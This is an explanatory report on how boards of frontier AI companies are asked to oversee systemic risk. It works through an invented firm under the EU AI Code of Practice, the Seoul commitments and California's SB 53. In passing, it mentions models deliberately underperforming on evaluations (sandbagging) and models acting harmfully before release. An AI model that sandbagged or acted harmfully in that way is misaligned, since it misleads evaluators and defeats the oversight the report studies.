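# What boards and management bodies are asked to do about systemic risk from frontier AI

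## Boards, management bodies and systemic risk

A company's board of directors oversees the people who run the company and is accountable for how they run it. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, approve the company's strategy and largest commitments, monitor the results, and replace the chief executive if things go badly. Since 2023, governments, researchers and some companies have argued that boards of the firms building the most capable AI models should also oversee the risk that a model causes large-scale harm.

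Executives run the company full time. They hire staff, decide what to build and deal with problems. Non-executive directors mostly work part time, meet a few times a year and depend on the executives for much of what they know about the company.

Larkfield is an invented company with 200 employees that trains one large AI model and sells access to it in Europe and the United States. Its board has five members. Two are the founders, who are also the chief executive and the head of research. The third is a partner in the venture fund that put in most of the money, and the other two are outsiders, a former hospital director and a retired auditor. The head of safety is not a director but attends when the directors invite her. When the founders want to train a bigger model, they draw up the plan and the budget, and the board decides whether to approve the spending. The board can also dismiss the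 chief executive, but if both founders oppose it, the investor and both outsiders must all vote in favor.

Many bodies called boards are not boards of directors. G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board that oversees its most advanced models. The company's description, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists its members as the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, all four are managers. Such a group may do useful work, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive, to whom its members presumably report.

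### One tier or two

Companies in the United States and Britain usually have a single board, on which executives, often including the chief executive, sit with outside directors. Larkfield has this one-tier structure. German law requires a stock corporation to have a management board that runs the company and a supervisory board that appoints the managers, oversees them and can dismiss them for good cause. Nobody may sit on both. If Larkfield were a German stock corporation, its founders would sit on the management board, and the investor and the two outsiders would sit on the supervisory board. The founders could no longer vote on their own dismissal. They would also no longer attend every supervisory meeting as fellow members, so the supervisory board would rely more on formal reports.

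EU rules have to work for companies with one board or two. The European Banking Authority's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025), for instance, covers banks with one board, two boards or some other structure, and states no preference among them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary tool that AI companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, is also neutral. Its key term is "management body", which the glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines as a corporate organ, appointed under national law, with an executive and a supervisory function. The executive function is "setting the organisation's strategy, objectives, and overall direction" and managing the company day to day. The supervisory function is overseeing and monitoring executive decisions. Depending on national law, different people within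 one body or distinct parts of the body may perform the two functions.

The executive and supervisory functions are kinds of work, and one person can do both. They are easy to assign in Germany, where the management board performs the executive function and the supervisory board the supervisory one, even though German law treats the boards as two organs and the Code treats them as two parts of one. Larkfield is harder because its directors approve the strategy together. The former hospital director does executive work, in the Code's sense, when she votes on the strategy, and supervisory work when she asks the chief executive why he has departed from it.

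It is less clear whether a head of safety belongs to the management body. The Code's examples of people in the executive function include a head of research, a chief risk officer and a vice president for the safety framework. In American companies, such people often have no seat on the board. If that excludes them from the "corporate organ", the examples rarely fit the companies that matter most, so the management body probably includes senior executives who are not on the board.

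European banking law settles this point in a definition that closely resembles the Code's. The Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 governs how EU banks organise and supervise themselves. In its *Article 3 Definitions* (2020), a bank's management body has the power to set "strategy, objectives and overall direction", and it must "oversee and monitor management decision-making". The Code lists the same three things to set and uses the same two verbs, but has "executive" in place of "management". The directive also expressly includes "the persons who effectively direct the business", which the Code leaves out. A 2024 amendment, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)663* (2024), added a "management body in its management function", the counterpart of the Code's executive function. The Code's glossary gives no origin for its wording. The drafters may well have worked from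 the directive, but the only evidence is the resemblance.

### Which models, and which risks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies signed a set of voluntary promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because this definition is relative, an unchanged model can stop counting as frontier AI when more capable models appear.

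Legislators have turned to a criterion that is easier to measure, the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide to the state's law SB 53 by the law firm Orrick, the law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of that. Suppose Larkfield used 4 × 10^25 operations to train its model. The model would fall under the EU's presumption but outside California's definition, and its status under the Seoul wording would depend on how capable competing models were at the time.

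In a statement published with the final text, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, let companies contest the presumption quickly, or consider measures other than computation. If none of this happens, board duties designed for a few companies will apply to many that are far from the frontier.

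"Systemic risk" has a legal definition of its own. (In finance the phrase means the danger that one failing bank brings down others, which is a different matter.) Risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
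- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, the line of companies that build products on the model and the people who use them.

Suppose tests show that Larkfield's next model can find unknown flaws in hospital software and write working attacks for someone with little skill. Older models could not do this. Hospitals in many countries run the same software, and any customer who builds a product on the model may pass the ability on. All three conditions hold. Large-scale cyber-attack is one of four risks that Code signatories must always consider. The others are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model;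 and large-scale manipulation of people.

If an employer used Larkfield's model to sort job applications and the model marked down women, that would harm fundamental rights, and with enough customers the harm could spread widely. But much weaker models have the same fault, so the harm is hard to call specific to frontier capabilities. The Code nevertheless includes non-discrimination among the examples that companies should draw on when they look for systemic risks. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a critical study of the Act, that the law has turned systemic risk into a flexible and uncertain legal category, and cases like this one support his argument. In practice, the company first decides what counts as a systemic risk, and a commercial team has every reason to define it narrowly.

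### Safety frameworks

A company makes such decisions in its safety framework, a written policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does when a model reaches a set level of risk. The Seoul signatories promised to publish one. Signatories of the EU Code write a "Safety and Security Framework". In California, large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and update it every year, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains.

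The Code requires the framework to describe when the company will run quick tests during a model's development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it will need at each level of risk, or "tier", and who is responsible for what. Larkfield might set its first tier for cyber-attack at a model that finds known flaws, and its second at one that finds unknown flaws and exploits them for an unskilled user. It would release a second-tier model only to vetted customers and monitor what they do with it. The company must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. This estimate may be the most useful part of the document for directors, because it gives them a rough idea of how long they have before a hard decision.

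A Code signatory must have "confirmed" its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. Confirmation means whatever approval the company's own governance procedures require, and the definition does not mention the board.

### Why this is not ordinary business risk

Boards routinely deal with risks such as a failed product, a factory fire or a customer who doesn't pay. The company bears most of the loss in these cases, so directors who look after its interests will also look after the risk. But most of the harm from a hospital attack would fall on patients who have no connection to Larkfield.

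In a hypothetical example, Larkfield is worth $2 billion and would gain $100 million by releasing its new model now instead of waiting for better safeguards. Early release brings a 1% chance of attacks that cost $20 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, and they profit from early release. The expected loss to society as a whole is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, which is twice the gain.

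This weakens a common argument for board oversight. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal to bring established risk management into AI companies, describes the board as the only body that oversees senior management's decisions and as the one responsible for the longer view. The argument is that without a board, managers may chase short-term results and ignore risk. That is true, but a patient board that thinks only of shareholders would still release the model in the example, because impatience isn't the problem there. Oversight helps only if directors also give weight to harm to outsiders, and how far they may do that depends on their duties in company law. Chemical plants and banks also put outsiders at risk, so regulators have long written rules for how such companies govern themselves.

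The harm may also be impossible to undo. Companies usually learn from losses. They recall the product, compensate the buyers and change the design. But thieves who copy a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, keep the copy for good. In the Code, the European Commission lists irreversibility as a contributing characteristic of systemic risk, along with speed and the power of a few people to cause disproportionate damage. A risk can be systemic without these characteristics, but when they are present, a board that asks questions only after the first bad result is asking too late.

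The evidence is also hard for directors to judge. Larkfield's retired auditor can read a set of accounts because she knows the settled rules of accounting, but specialists have to test a model to find out what it can do. The Code's indicative qualifications for testers include a doctorate or equivalent research relevant to the risk, or three years' work in the field, and it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers also need access to a version of the model with few or no safeguards. Even then, a director cannot tell from a slide whether a low score means that the model lacks the skill, that the testers failed to draw it out, or that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

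In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe the field's standards and test methods as still at an early stage. They also note that test results become outdated as people find new ways around a model's safeguards. Even a perfect test of the model would miss weak controls on access to the weights, or a safety process that staff skip under pressure, and either can make a catastrophe more likely. Outside testers also mostly do not cover the period before release, when staff may misuse a model inside the company or the model itself may act harmfully. Gomez and colleagues therefore want boards to receive assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements that the company's governance, risk management and controls work. They found little sign that assurance at AI companies yet extends beyond technical tests and security certificates.

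### How boards entered the guidance, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, work on this subject came from researchers and individual companies, such as Anthropic, which set up a trust outside its board with a say in who sits on it. The Seoul commitments followed on 21 May 2024, with sixteen initial signatories according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. The companies agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for safety (*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*), wording that does not mention the board. Drafts of the EU Code appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the final version to 10 July 2025. The final version divides the work into four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and assigns oversight to the management body in its supervisory function or another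 suitable independent body. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a board committee, followed on 29 September 2026.

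## Overseeing risk as distinct from managing it: the EU Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how companies should organise themselves in the eighth of its ten commitments. Signatories define who is responsible for what (Measure 8.1), give those people adequate resources (Measure 8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). Boards have work to do under each measure, mostly checking that other people manage the risk well. If directors manage the risk themselves, nobody is left to check their work, so Measure 8.1 begins by dividing up the responsibilities.

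### One failure and four responsibilities

Suppose Larkfield's new model, which can attack hospital software, has reached the second tier of the company's framework, so only vetted customers may use it. Larkfield signs up 300 customers in three months, and then someone notices that 40 of them were never vetted.

The founder who heads research and the head of product own this risk. Under the Code, owning a risk means managing it by running the processes that assess and reduce it and leading the response to a serious incident. The Code gives a head of research and a head of product as its two examples of owners because their work creates the risk. Owners assign narrower responsibilities to managers below them, so a sales manager at Larkfield may own the vetting. She suspends the 40 accounts, and the head of product works out how they got through the vetting.

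The head of safety handles support and monitoring. She helped write the vetting checklist, which is support, and she found the 40 accounts by checking a sample of approvals, which is monitoring. A larger company might give this work to a chief risk officer or a vice president for the safety framework. Under the Code, the monitor should also conduct risk assessments, even though the owners are in charge of the "assessment and mitigation processes". Most likely, this means the monitor does the assessing, while the owners make sure it happens and act on the result. If a company doesn't write down how it divides this work, each side may wait for the other to run the tests.

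An auditor provides assurance. He would ask why Larkfield's controls let in 40 of the 300 customers, whether the head of safety takes samples often enough, and whether anybody acted when she raised a similar problem last year, but he wouldn't go through all 300 customers again. Monitoring and assurance both involve checking, but the head of safety is an executive who works alongside the owners, while the auditor reports to the people who oversee the executives. Her work is part of what he examines.

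Overseeing risk is the directors' job. At Larkfield, the investor, the former hospital director and the retired auditor might form a committee to do it. They read the auditor's report, ask the head of product to explain it, set a deadline for the repair and check on it afterward. They don't vet customers or rewrite the checklist. Good evidence of oversight would be minutes that record the question, the answer, the deadline and the later check, not just that the directors "noted" the report.

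Signatories allocate the four responsibilities across five levels of the company: the supervisory function of the management body (or another suitable independent body), its executive function, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external ones such as an outside auditor. A single responsibility can span several levels. Ownership at Larkfield runs from the head of research down to the sales manager, and assurance may come from inside or outside the company. Assurance providers are included only "if available", so a company without an audit department can still allocate all four responsibilities.

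Companies in other industries have long organised risk work in a similar way. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' version, the Three Lines Model, the owners of a risk form the first line, the specialists who support and monitor them form the second, and internal auditors form the third, with the board above them all. Two earlier drafts of the Code cited this model by name. Measure 8.1 keeps the structure but no longer names the model.

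### What signatories must do, and what is presumed to be enough

Signatories must define the four responsibilities clearly and allocate them in a way that suits their structure. All four are compulsory, since the glossary treats lists that open with "includes" as a minimum. A board committee and a chief risk officer are optional, but they are among a set of conditions linked to Measure 8.1. A signatory that meets all of these conditions, as appropriate for the risks from its models, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. The conditions are easier for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and for small mid-cap companies, the next size up.

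| Responsibility | Condition for most signatories | Easier condition for SMEs and small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One member of the supervisory function may carry the main responsibility |
| Ownership | Executives who run risk-creating work, such as research or product, and who assign narrower responsibilities to managers below them | None |
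| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not also run risk-creating work | At least one executive, with no repetition of the ban on running risk-creating work |
| Assurance | A relevant party, such as a head of internal audit, with an audit department or equivalent and, as appropriate, outside help | The supervisory function periodically assesses risk management itself, for example by approving the assessment of the framework |

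A company can also fulfil the measure in other ways. If Larkfield had no committee, its three non-executive directors could meet every month without the founders, question the head of safety and keep a record. That would probably be enough, but Larkfield would have to explain why, whereas a company with a committee starts with a presumption that it complies. Having a committee doesn't guarantee compliance, because the conditions apply "as appropriate for the systemic risks", and meeting for half an hour a year would be weak oversight of a model that can attack hospitals.

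By late 2025, few companies had promised this much in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. These scores measure what the frameworks promise, and a company may well have an audit department that its framework doesn't mention.

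A Code signatory's full framework should still cover this point, since it has to set out who is responsible for what. Outsiders may never see that part, because signatories publish only a summary, and they do so only if and as far as it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this rule for limiting public scrutiny of companies' safety practices. The AI Office gets the unredacted framework within five business days of the framework's confirmation, and it can ask for a record of the company's key decisions on systemic risk. Most of the evidence that a board is doing its job will therefore stay in company files until the AI Office asks for it.

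Gomez and colleagues describe three levels at which auditors could provide assurance. Model audits would check whether the dangerous-capability tests are valid and the filters work. System audits would check the surrounding system, including access controls, monitoring and protection of the weights. Governance audits would check release decisions, escalation and the board's own oversight. A model audit would miss Larkfield's 40 customers because the model behaved as expected, but a system audit would find them.

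Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date, and model audits as the most expensive and the quickest to do so. They also cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so roughly three releases would pass between annual audits. For a company like Larkfield, the most practical staffing arrangement they compare is probably an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The executive would propose an audit plan for the coming months, and the board would approve it. The approved plan is also useful evidence of what the directors wanted to find out.

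### Why the monitor may not run research or product

The one outright prohibition in the conditions is that the executive who supports and monitors risk management "must not also be responsible" for the work that may create the risk, such as research and product development.

Suppose Larkfield's head of research is also its monitor, and his bonus depends on releasing the model in June. In May a test gives an ambiguous result, and a proper repeat would take 20 business days. As monitor he ought to order the repeat, but he would lose his bonus if he did. He could make the wrong decision without being dishonest, because he designed the model and expects it to behave as intended, so he will find it easy to believe that the test was faulty.

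Separating the monitor from the risk owners can leave the monitor with less expertise, because the people who understand a new model best are usually the ones who trained it. A monitor from outside research may miss things or lack the standing to interrupt a training run. The Code addresses standing by placing the monitor in the executive function, alongside the risk owners. It does less about expertise, although Measure 8.2 entitles the monitor to information and knowledge.

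The prohibition also leaves a gap, because the monitor may not run research but may report to the person who does. If Larkfield's head of safety works for the head of research, he sets her pay and approves her budget, so she has much the same conflict of interest as he would if he were the monitor. Measure 8.3 mentions independence for staff who assess risk, but only as one example of a healthy culture. Larkfield's board could close the gap by having her report to the chief executive and by meeting her regularly without executives present. The dates of those meetings would also show that the directors were hearing from her directly.

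### What smaller firms may leave out

Under EU rules, a company is generally an SME if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Small mid-caps can have up to 749 employees, with higher financial limits. Larkfield, with 200 employees and modest sales, would be an SME.

Larkfield could then give the main responsibility for oversight to the retired auditor alone. The head of research could arguably monitor the risk as well as own it, because the condition for smaller firms does not ban combining the two jobs. Instead of having an audit, the directors could approve the yearly assessment of the framework, which the company's own staff may have written. If Larkfield used every concession, the same founder would own and monitor the risk and one part-time director would oversee him. Nobody outside management would have gathered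 any evidence, so it is unclear who would have found the 40 customers.

The recitals justify the concessions as a matter of proportion. A company of 200 people can rarely afford an audit department, but its headcount is a poor guide to the danger, which depends on the model. The recitals also say that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. Since even the easier conditions apply only as appropriate for the systemic risks from the company's models, the AI Office could argue that Larkfield, whose model can attack hospitals, should not use all of them at once. The text leaves this open. The sensible course for a small company is to use the concession on oversight only if it must, keep the monitor out of research, and pay an outside auditor for a few weeks a year.

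### People, money, information and computing power

Under Measure 8.2, management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with responsibilities under Measure 8.1. The measure lists people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Computing power is on the list because testing a model takes the same scarce chips as training one. If the training team always gets the chips first, the safety team runs shorter tests, which can miss abilities that a patient attacker would find.

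At Larkfield, the head of safety might ask for six more staff and three weeks on a tenth of the chips, and get four staff and one week because the next training run has priority. The directors don't have to rule on each item, but they must know about the shortfall and its consequences. The best evidence that they knew would be a paper setting out what she asked for, what she got and which tests the team cut short as a result. An approved annual budget with a line for "safety" would be much weaker evidence, since directors can approve a total without knowing whether it covers the work.

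The measure gives boards no figure for judging whether resources are adequate. The December 2024 draft suggested that, for the most severe risks, engineers should spend 75% as many hours on drawing out a model's full abilities in tests as on the company's largest project outside safety. It also suggested that larger companies devote 10% of their research hours to open-ended safety work. These potential indicators had round-number targets, and nobody could say that 10% was right and 8% wrong, but they would have given directors something to ask about. The drafters later removed all such indicators from the Code. Directors could still request the same ratios for their own company and track them from one model to the next.

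Oversight is itself one of the responsibilities in Measure 8.1, so the directors who do it are among the people entitled to resources under Measure 8.2. Larkfield's committee could cite Measure 8.2 when it asks for a part-time adviser who can read test results. The measure applies only to management bodies and doesn't allow "another suitable independent body" as a substitute. A company can therefore assign oversight of its risk processes to a body outside its board, but its own management body still has to oversee the resources.

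### Risk culture and its indicators

Measure 8.3 asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to make sure that the people with responsibilities take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk. Seven examples show what this might look like:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
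- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the staff who assess risk have enough independence to be unbiased.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff know the reporting channels, understand the framework and feel comfortable raising concerns.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year.
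- The company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

These examples differ in how much they would prove. A speech by the chief executive proves little because it is easy to give. A survey is better evidence, especially if the directors see the full results by team and compare them over several years. The number of internal reports is hard to interpret, because a year without any may mean that nothing went wrong or that people were afraid to speak. It helps if the directors also follow a few reports from start to finish and see what happened to the people who made them.

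Incentives are the strongest evidence of a company's risk culture, and directors can change them directly because boards usually set top executives' pay. If half of the bonus of Larkfield's head of research depends on a release date, he has a financial reason to resist every extra week of testing, and staff will notice. A board that tied part of that bonus to the quality of risk management instead, and recorded why, would do more for the risk culture than speeches would.

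In March 2025 the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the AI Office. In the final version, non-retaliation is the last example in a list joined by "and/or". The EU's whistleblower directive and the national laws that implement it still protect workers, and the recitals expressly leave those laws untouched. But in a statement that accompanies the European Commission's text, the chairs who led the drafting called whistleblower protection a legal gap and asked the AI Office to open its own channel for anonymous disclosures. Until that gap closes, a board that wants to hear bad news should treat non-retaliation as a firm rule.

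### Three hard cases

Maiziere (2025) notes in *EU's AI Code of Practice*, a briefing for the trade association techUK, that the AI Act covers providers wherever they are established. Many signatories to the Code therefore have a one-tier American board. A chief executive who sits on such a board helps to oversee their own work whenever it reviews risk as a whole. A committee without executives solves most of the problem, and the Code's definition of the management body allows for one.

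The Code's literal text doesn't forbid Larkfield's chief executive from joining the committee, because it bans only the monitor from combining jobs. But under the recitals, signatories are to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a committee that includes the person it is supposed to watch defeats that purpose. The chief executive should come to answer questions and leave before the directors discuss his answers. The full board can go on approving the strategy and the budget as before.

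Google DeepMind, owned by Alphabet, is the best-known AI laboratory that belongs to a listed company. In a hypothetical case, a listed group called Harrow, with 30,000 employees, buys the laboratory Larkfield. Larkfield remains a separate company, but its board now consists of the founder who is chief executive, Harrow's finance director and Harrow's general counsel.

If Larkfield is the signatory, its own board is the management body. Harrow's two managers can outvote the founder and dismiss him, so they have the formal power to act as overseers. But both work for Harrow's chief executive, who may have promised the new model to shareholders. They also can't do much under Measure 8.2 if another division of Harrow allocates the chips.

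If Harrow is the signatory, oversight can go to the audit committee of its board. That committee has power over the whole group, and its members don't work for Harrow's managers. But it may have twenty businesses on its agenda and spend only ten minutes a quarter on AI. The risk owners must then be executives of Harrow, perhaps two levels above the people who train the model, so the chain of narrower responsibilities below them matters much more.

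Larkfield could also sign the Code and assign oversight to Harrow's audit committee as "another suitable independent body", since Measure 8.1 does not require the body to belong to the signatory. This is probably the best arrangement, as long as Larkfield's auditor reports directly to the committee and not through Harrow's managers. A useful test is who could refuse the money, the chips or the release, because oversight by anyone else depends on that person's goodwill. Harrow's ownership would also end Larkfield's access to the concessions for smaller firms, because the EU's size rules generally require a company to count the staff of the group that controls it.

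Larkfield, again an independent company, invites five professors to form a Safety Council with no legal power. The council meets four times a year and writes recommendations, but it can't vote on anything, and the chief executive can dissolve it at any time. Could it be the "suitable independent body" that oversees systemic risk?

The Code doesn't define independence for such bodies. Its glossary does define "independent external", the standard for outside evaluators, as not depending on the company financially, operationally or in management, and not being under its control. The council doesn't meet that standard, since its existence depends on the chief executive. G42's Frontier AI Governance Board, whose members are managers, would more clearly fail to meet it if the company relied on the board for this purpose.

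A council with no power over Larkfield may still be able to oversee its risk management, because oversight doesn't require a veto. It could do this meaningfully if the company had to give it the information it asked for, if management could not remove its members, and if the board had to answer its findings in writing. Without these conditions it is an advisory group, even if its members are distinguished.

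The Code makes the problem worse by letting signatories assign oversight to the supervisory function or another suitable body, and by letting assurance go to either. Larkfield could send the auditor's reports to its council and nothing to its directors, who alone can dismiss the chief executive, and still claim to have followed the wording. The simplest safeguard is for the directors to receive everything the council receives.

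### How the drafts changed

The option of an outside body came from companies and others who objected that earlier drafts suited only one kind of organisation. The drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and changed the passages about boards each time.

The first draft, in November 2024, was brief. It asked companies to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk at board level or its equivalent, for instance by setting up a risk committee, and to present a yearly assessment of their framework to the board. The drafters were unsure whether this was enough and asked readers for other examples.

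The second draft, which followed in December 2024 and which the Communia association posted as *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), replaced "board" with "management body". The drafters explained that companies divide responsibility in different ways, and they cited Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as an example of established usage. However, the definition in the final glossary reads more like banking law.

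This draft also set the highest expectations for boards. Its potential performance indicators for larger companies included a chief risk officer with a well-staffed department, an audit or risk committee, and an internal audit department reporting directly to that committee. Directors would have access to at least all the information the company documents for the AI Office. At least twice a year, they would receive an assessment of whether the framework was adequate. There would also be a check on whether the company had followed it.

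Some of those consulted called the commitment on responsibilities too prescriptive. The drafters attributed this partly to people mistaking the indicators for obligations. Others asked which existing standards would count as compliance. Providers in particular complained that the assessments would create paperwork without making anyone safer. The drafters didn't name the objectors, so it is impossible to say which companies pressed hardest on the duties of boards.

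The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped the indicators and turned their main points into conditions for a presumption. It also added an easier route, which let a company benefit from the presumption by following any one of four general texts, among them the Three Lines Model and ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management. ISO 31000 is a general guide for any organisation, so a laboratory might have met the measure without appointing a committee for systemic risk. When the European Commission announced the draft, it reported that the chairs wanted to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt.

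The final version has no such route, which makes it stricter. Owners also became explicitly responsible for managing the response to serious incidents, and the check on whether a company has followed its framework, which the third draft had removed, came back. In other respects the text became looser:

- Under the third draft's detailed conditions, only a committee of the supervisory function could oversee systemic risk. Now an independent council or board will do.
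- Internal auditors had to be organisationally independent of the executives and follow their profession's standards. Now the company's assurance activities must be "appropriate", and an "equivalent" can replace the audit department.
- The concessions for SMEs now extend to small mid-caps.

The drafters explained their earlier changes in notes, but the final Commitment 8 has none, so the reasons for the last changes can only be guessed. The looser wording on audit fits the complaint that the text was too prescriptive.

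The omission that most affects directors concerns assessments of whether a company's framework is adequate. The third draft required the company to give each completed assessment to its board, or an equivalent body, within five business days. Measure 1.3 of the final version still requires an assessment at least once a year but no longer requires the company to show it to the directors. Larkfield's committee would have to ask for the assessment or write the duty to share it into the company's own rules.

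## How binding each duty is

If directors neglect the work Commitment 8 of the Code gives them, the European Commission may eventually fine the company, but it can't fine the directors. Under American company law, shareholders can sue the directors themselves, but they rarely win. People use the word "duty" for both, and also for promises that nobody can enforce.

| Kind of duty | Who owes it, and to whom | Who can enforce it | What a breach can lead to |
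|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise, such as the Seoul commitments | The company, to governments and the public | Nobody directly | Criticism and lost trust |
| Voluntary code tied to a law, such as the EU Code | The signatory, to the Commission | The AI Office, through the AI Act | The company loses its easiest way to show that it obeys the Act |
| Statute, such as the AI Act or California's SB 53 | The company, to the state | The Commission, or a state's attorney general | Fines and, in the EU, limits on selling the model |
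| Oversight duty in company law | Directors and officers personally, to the company and its shareholders | Shareholders, suing on the company's behalf | Damages paid to the company, often by insurers |

### What companies promised in Seoul

The first five of the eight Frontier AI Safety Commitments are about risk. Companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they will stay below those thresholds, follow a set process if a model reaches a threshold, and keep getting better at all of this. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below the thresholds.

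Under Commitment VI, signatories promise to adhere to the first five commitments, partly by developing and "continuously reviewing" internal accountability and governance frameworks and by assigning the necessary roles, responsibilities and resources. The remaining two commitments concern openness toward governments and the public.

In announcing the agreement, the UK government described commitment VI as a promise of "accountable governance structures". But the commitment doesn't mention boards, so Larkfield could keep it by giving the head of safety a clear job description, a budget and the task of reviewing both each quarter, without its directors ever seeing the framework. The text that AGORA reproduces also allows the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", as long as they explain the change in public.

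The commitments provide no penalty for signatories that do not publish a safety framework. The deadline for publishing one was a summit in Paris. Shortly before it, on 7 February 2025, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the sixteen original signatories (MLex, 2025). By late 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, named 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as signatories without one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight companies that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories it names.

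Mistral AI has also signed the EU Code, which doesn't oblige signatories to publish their full frameworks. A company could therefore comply with the Code and still break the promise it made in Seoul.

It is harder to tell whether the other twelve do what their frameworks describe. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a proposal for outside checks, concludes that companies' compliance often remains unclear, although Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning such reviews. The frameworks have become fuller since then, but *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the campaign group Future of Life Institute's assessment of the leading companies, found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and "clear decision authority". If a framework doesn't name who makes a decision, nobody can show that the wrong person or body made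 it.

A public promise can still have legal effects. If Larkfield told customers that its board reviews every release, but the board had never reviewed one, American regulators could treat the claim as deceptive, and investors who relied on it could sue. These cases depend on a specific false statement, which would be hard to prove against a company that promised only "sufficient resources."

### The AI Act and the Code

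Article 55 of the AI Act is a statutory duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives them four tasks:

- evaluate the model by methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that may stem from the model's development;
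- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not mention boards or any other part of a company's governance. The link to directors comes from the Code, which treats good governance as part of assessing and reducing risk. Providers "may rely on codes of practice" to show that they comply, until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request) replaces them. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

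The European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool. Signatories can therefore point to a text that regulators have already accepted, while other companies have to design and defend their own system. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

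But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's objectives as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The approval covers the Code's text, and a company can still apply it badly. Suppose Larkfield has a risk committee, a separate monitor and an internal auditor, and so is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. If its testers used an outdated method and missed the model's ability to attack hospitals, the Commission could still find that Larkfield had breached Article 55. EU courts, which have the final say on what the Act means, could also disagree with the Code's drafters.

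Conversely, Larkfield might ignore Measure 8.1 and still comply with Article 55 if it could show that its arrangements worked as well, though this would be difficult for a company with no oversight at all. The Code's duties for boards therefore bind signatories only indirectly, as part of the evidence that they comply with a law about risk.

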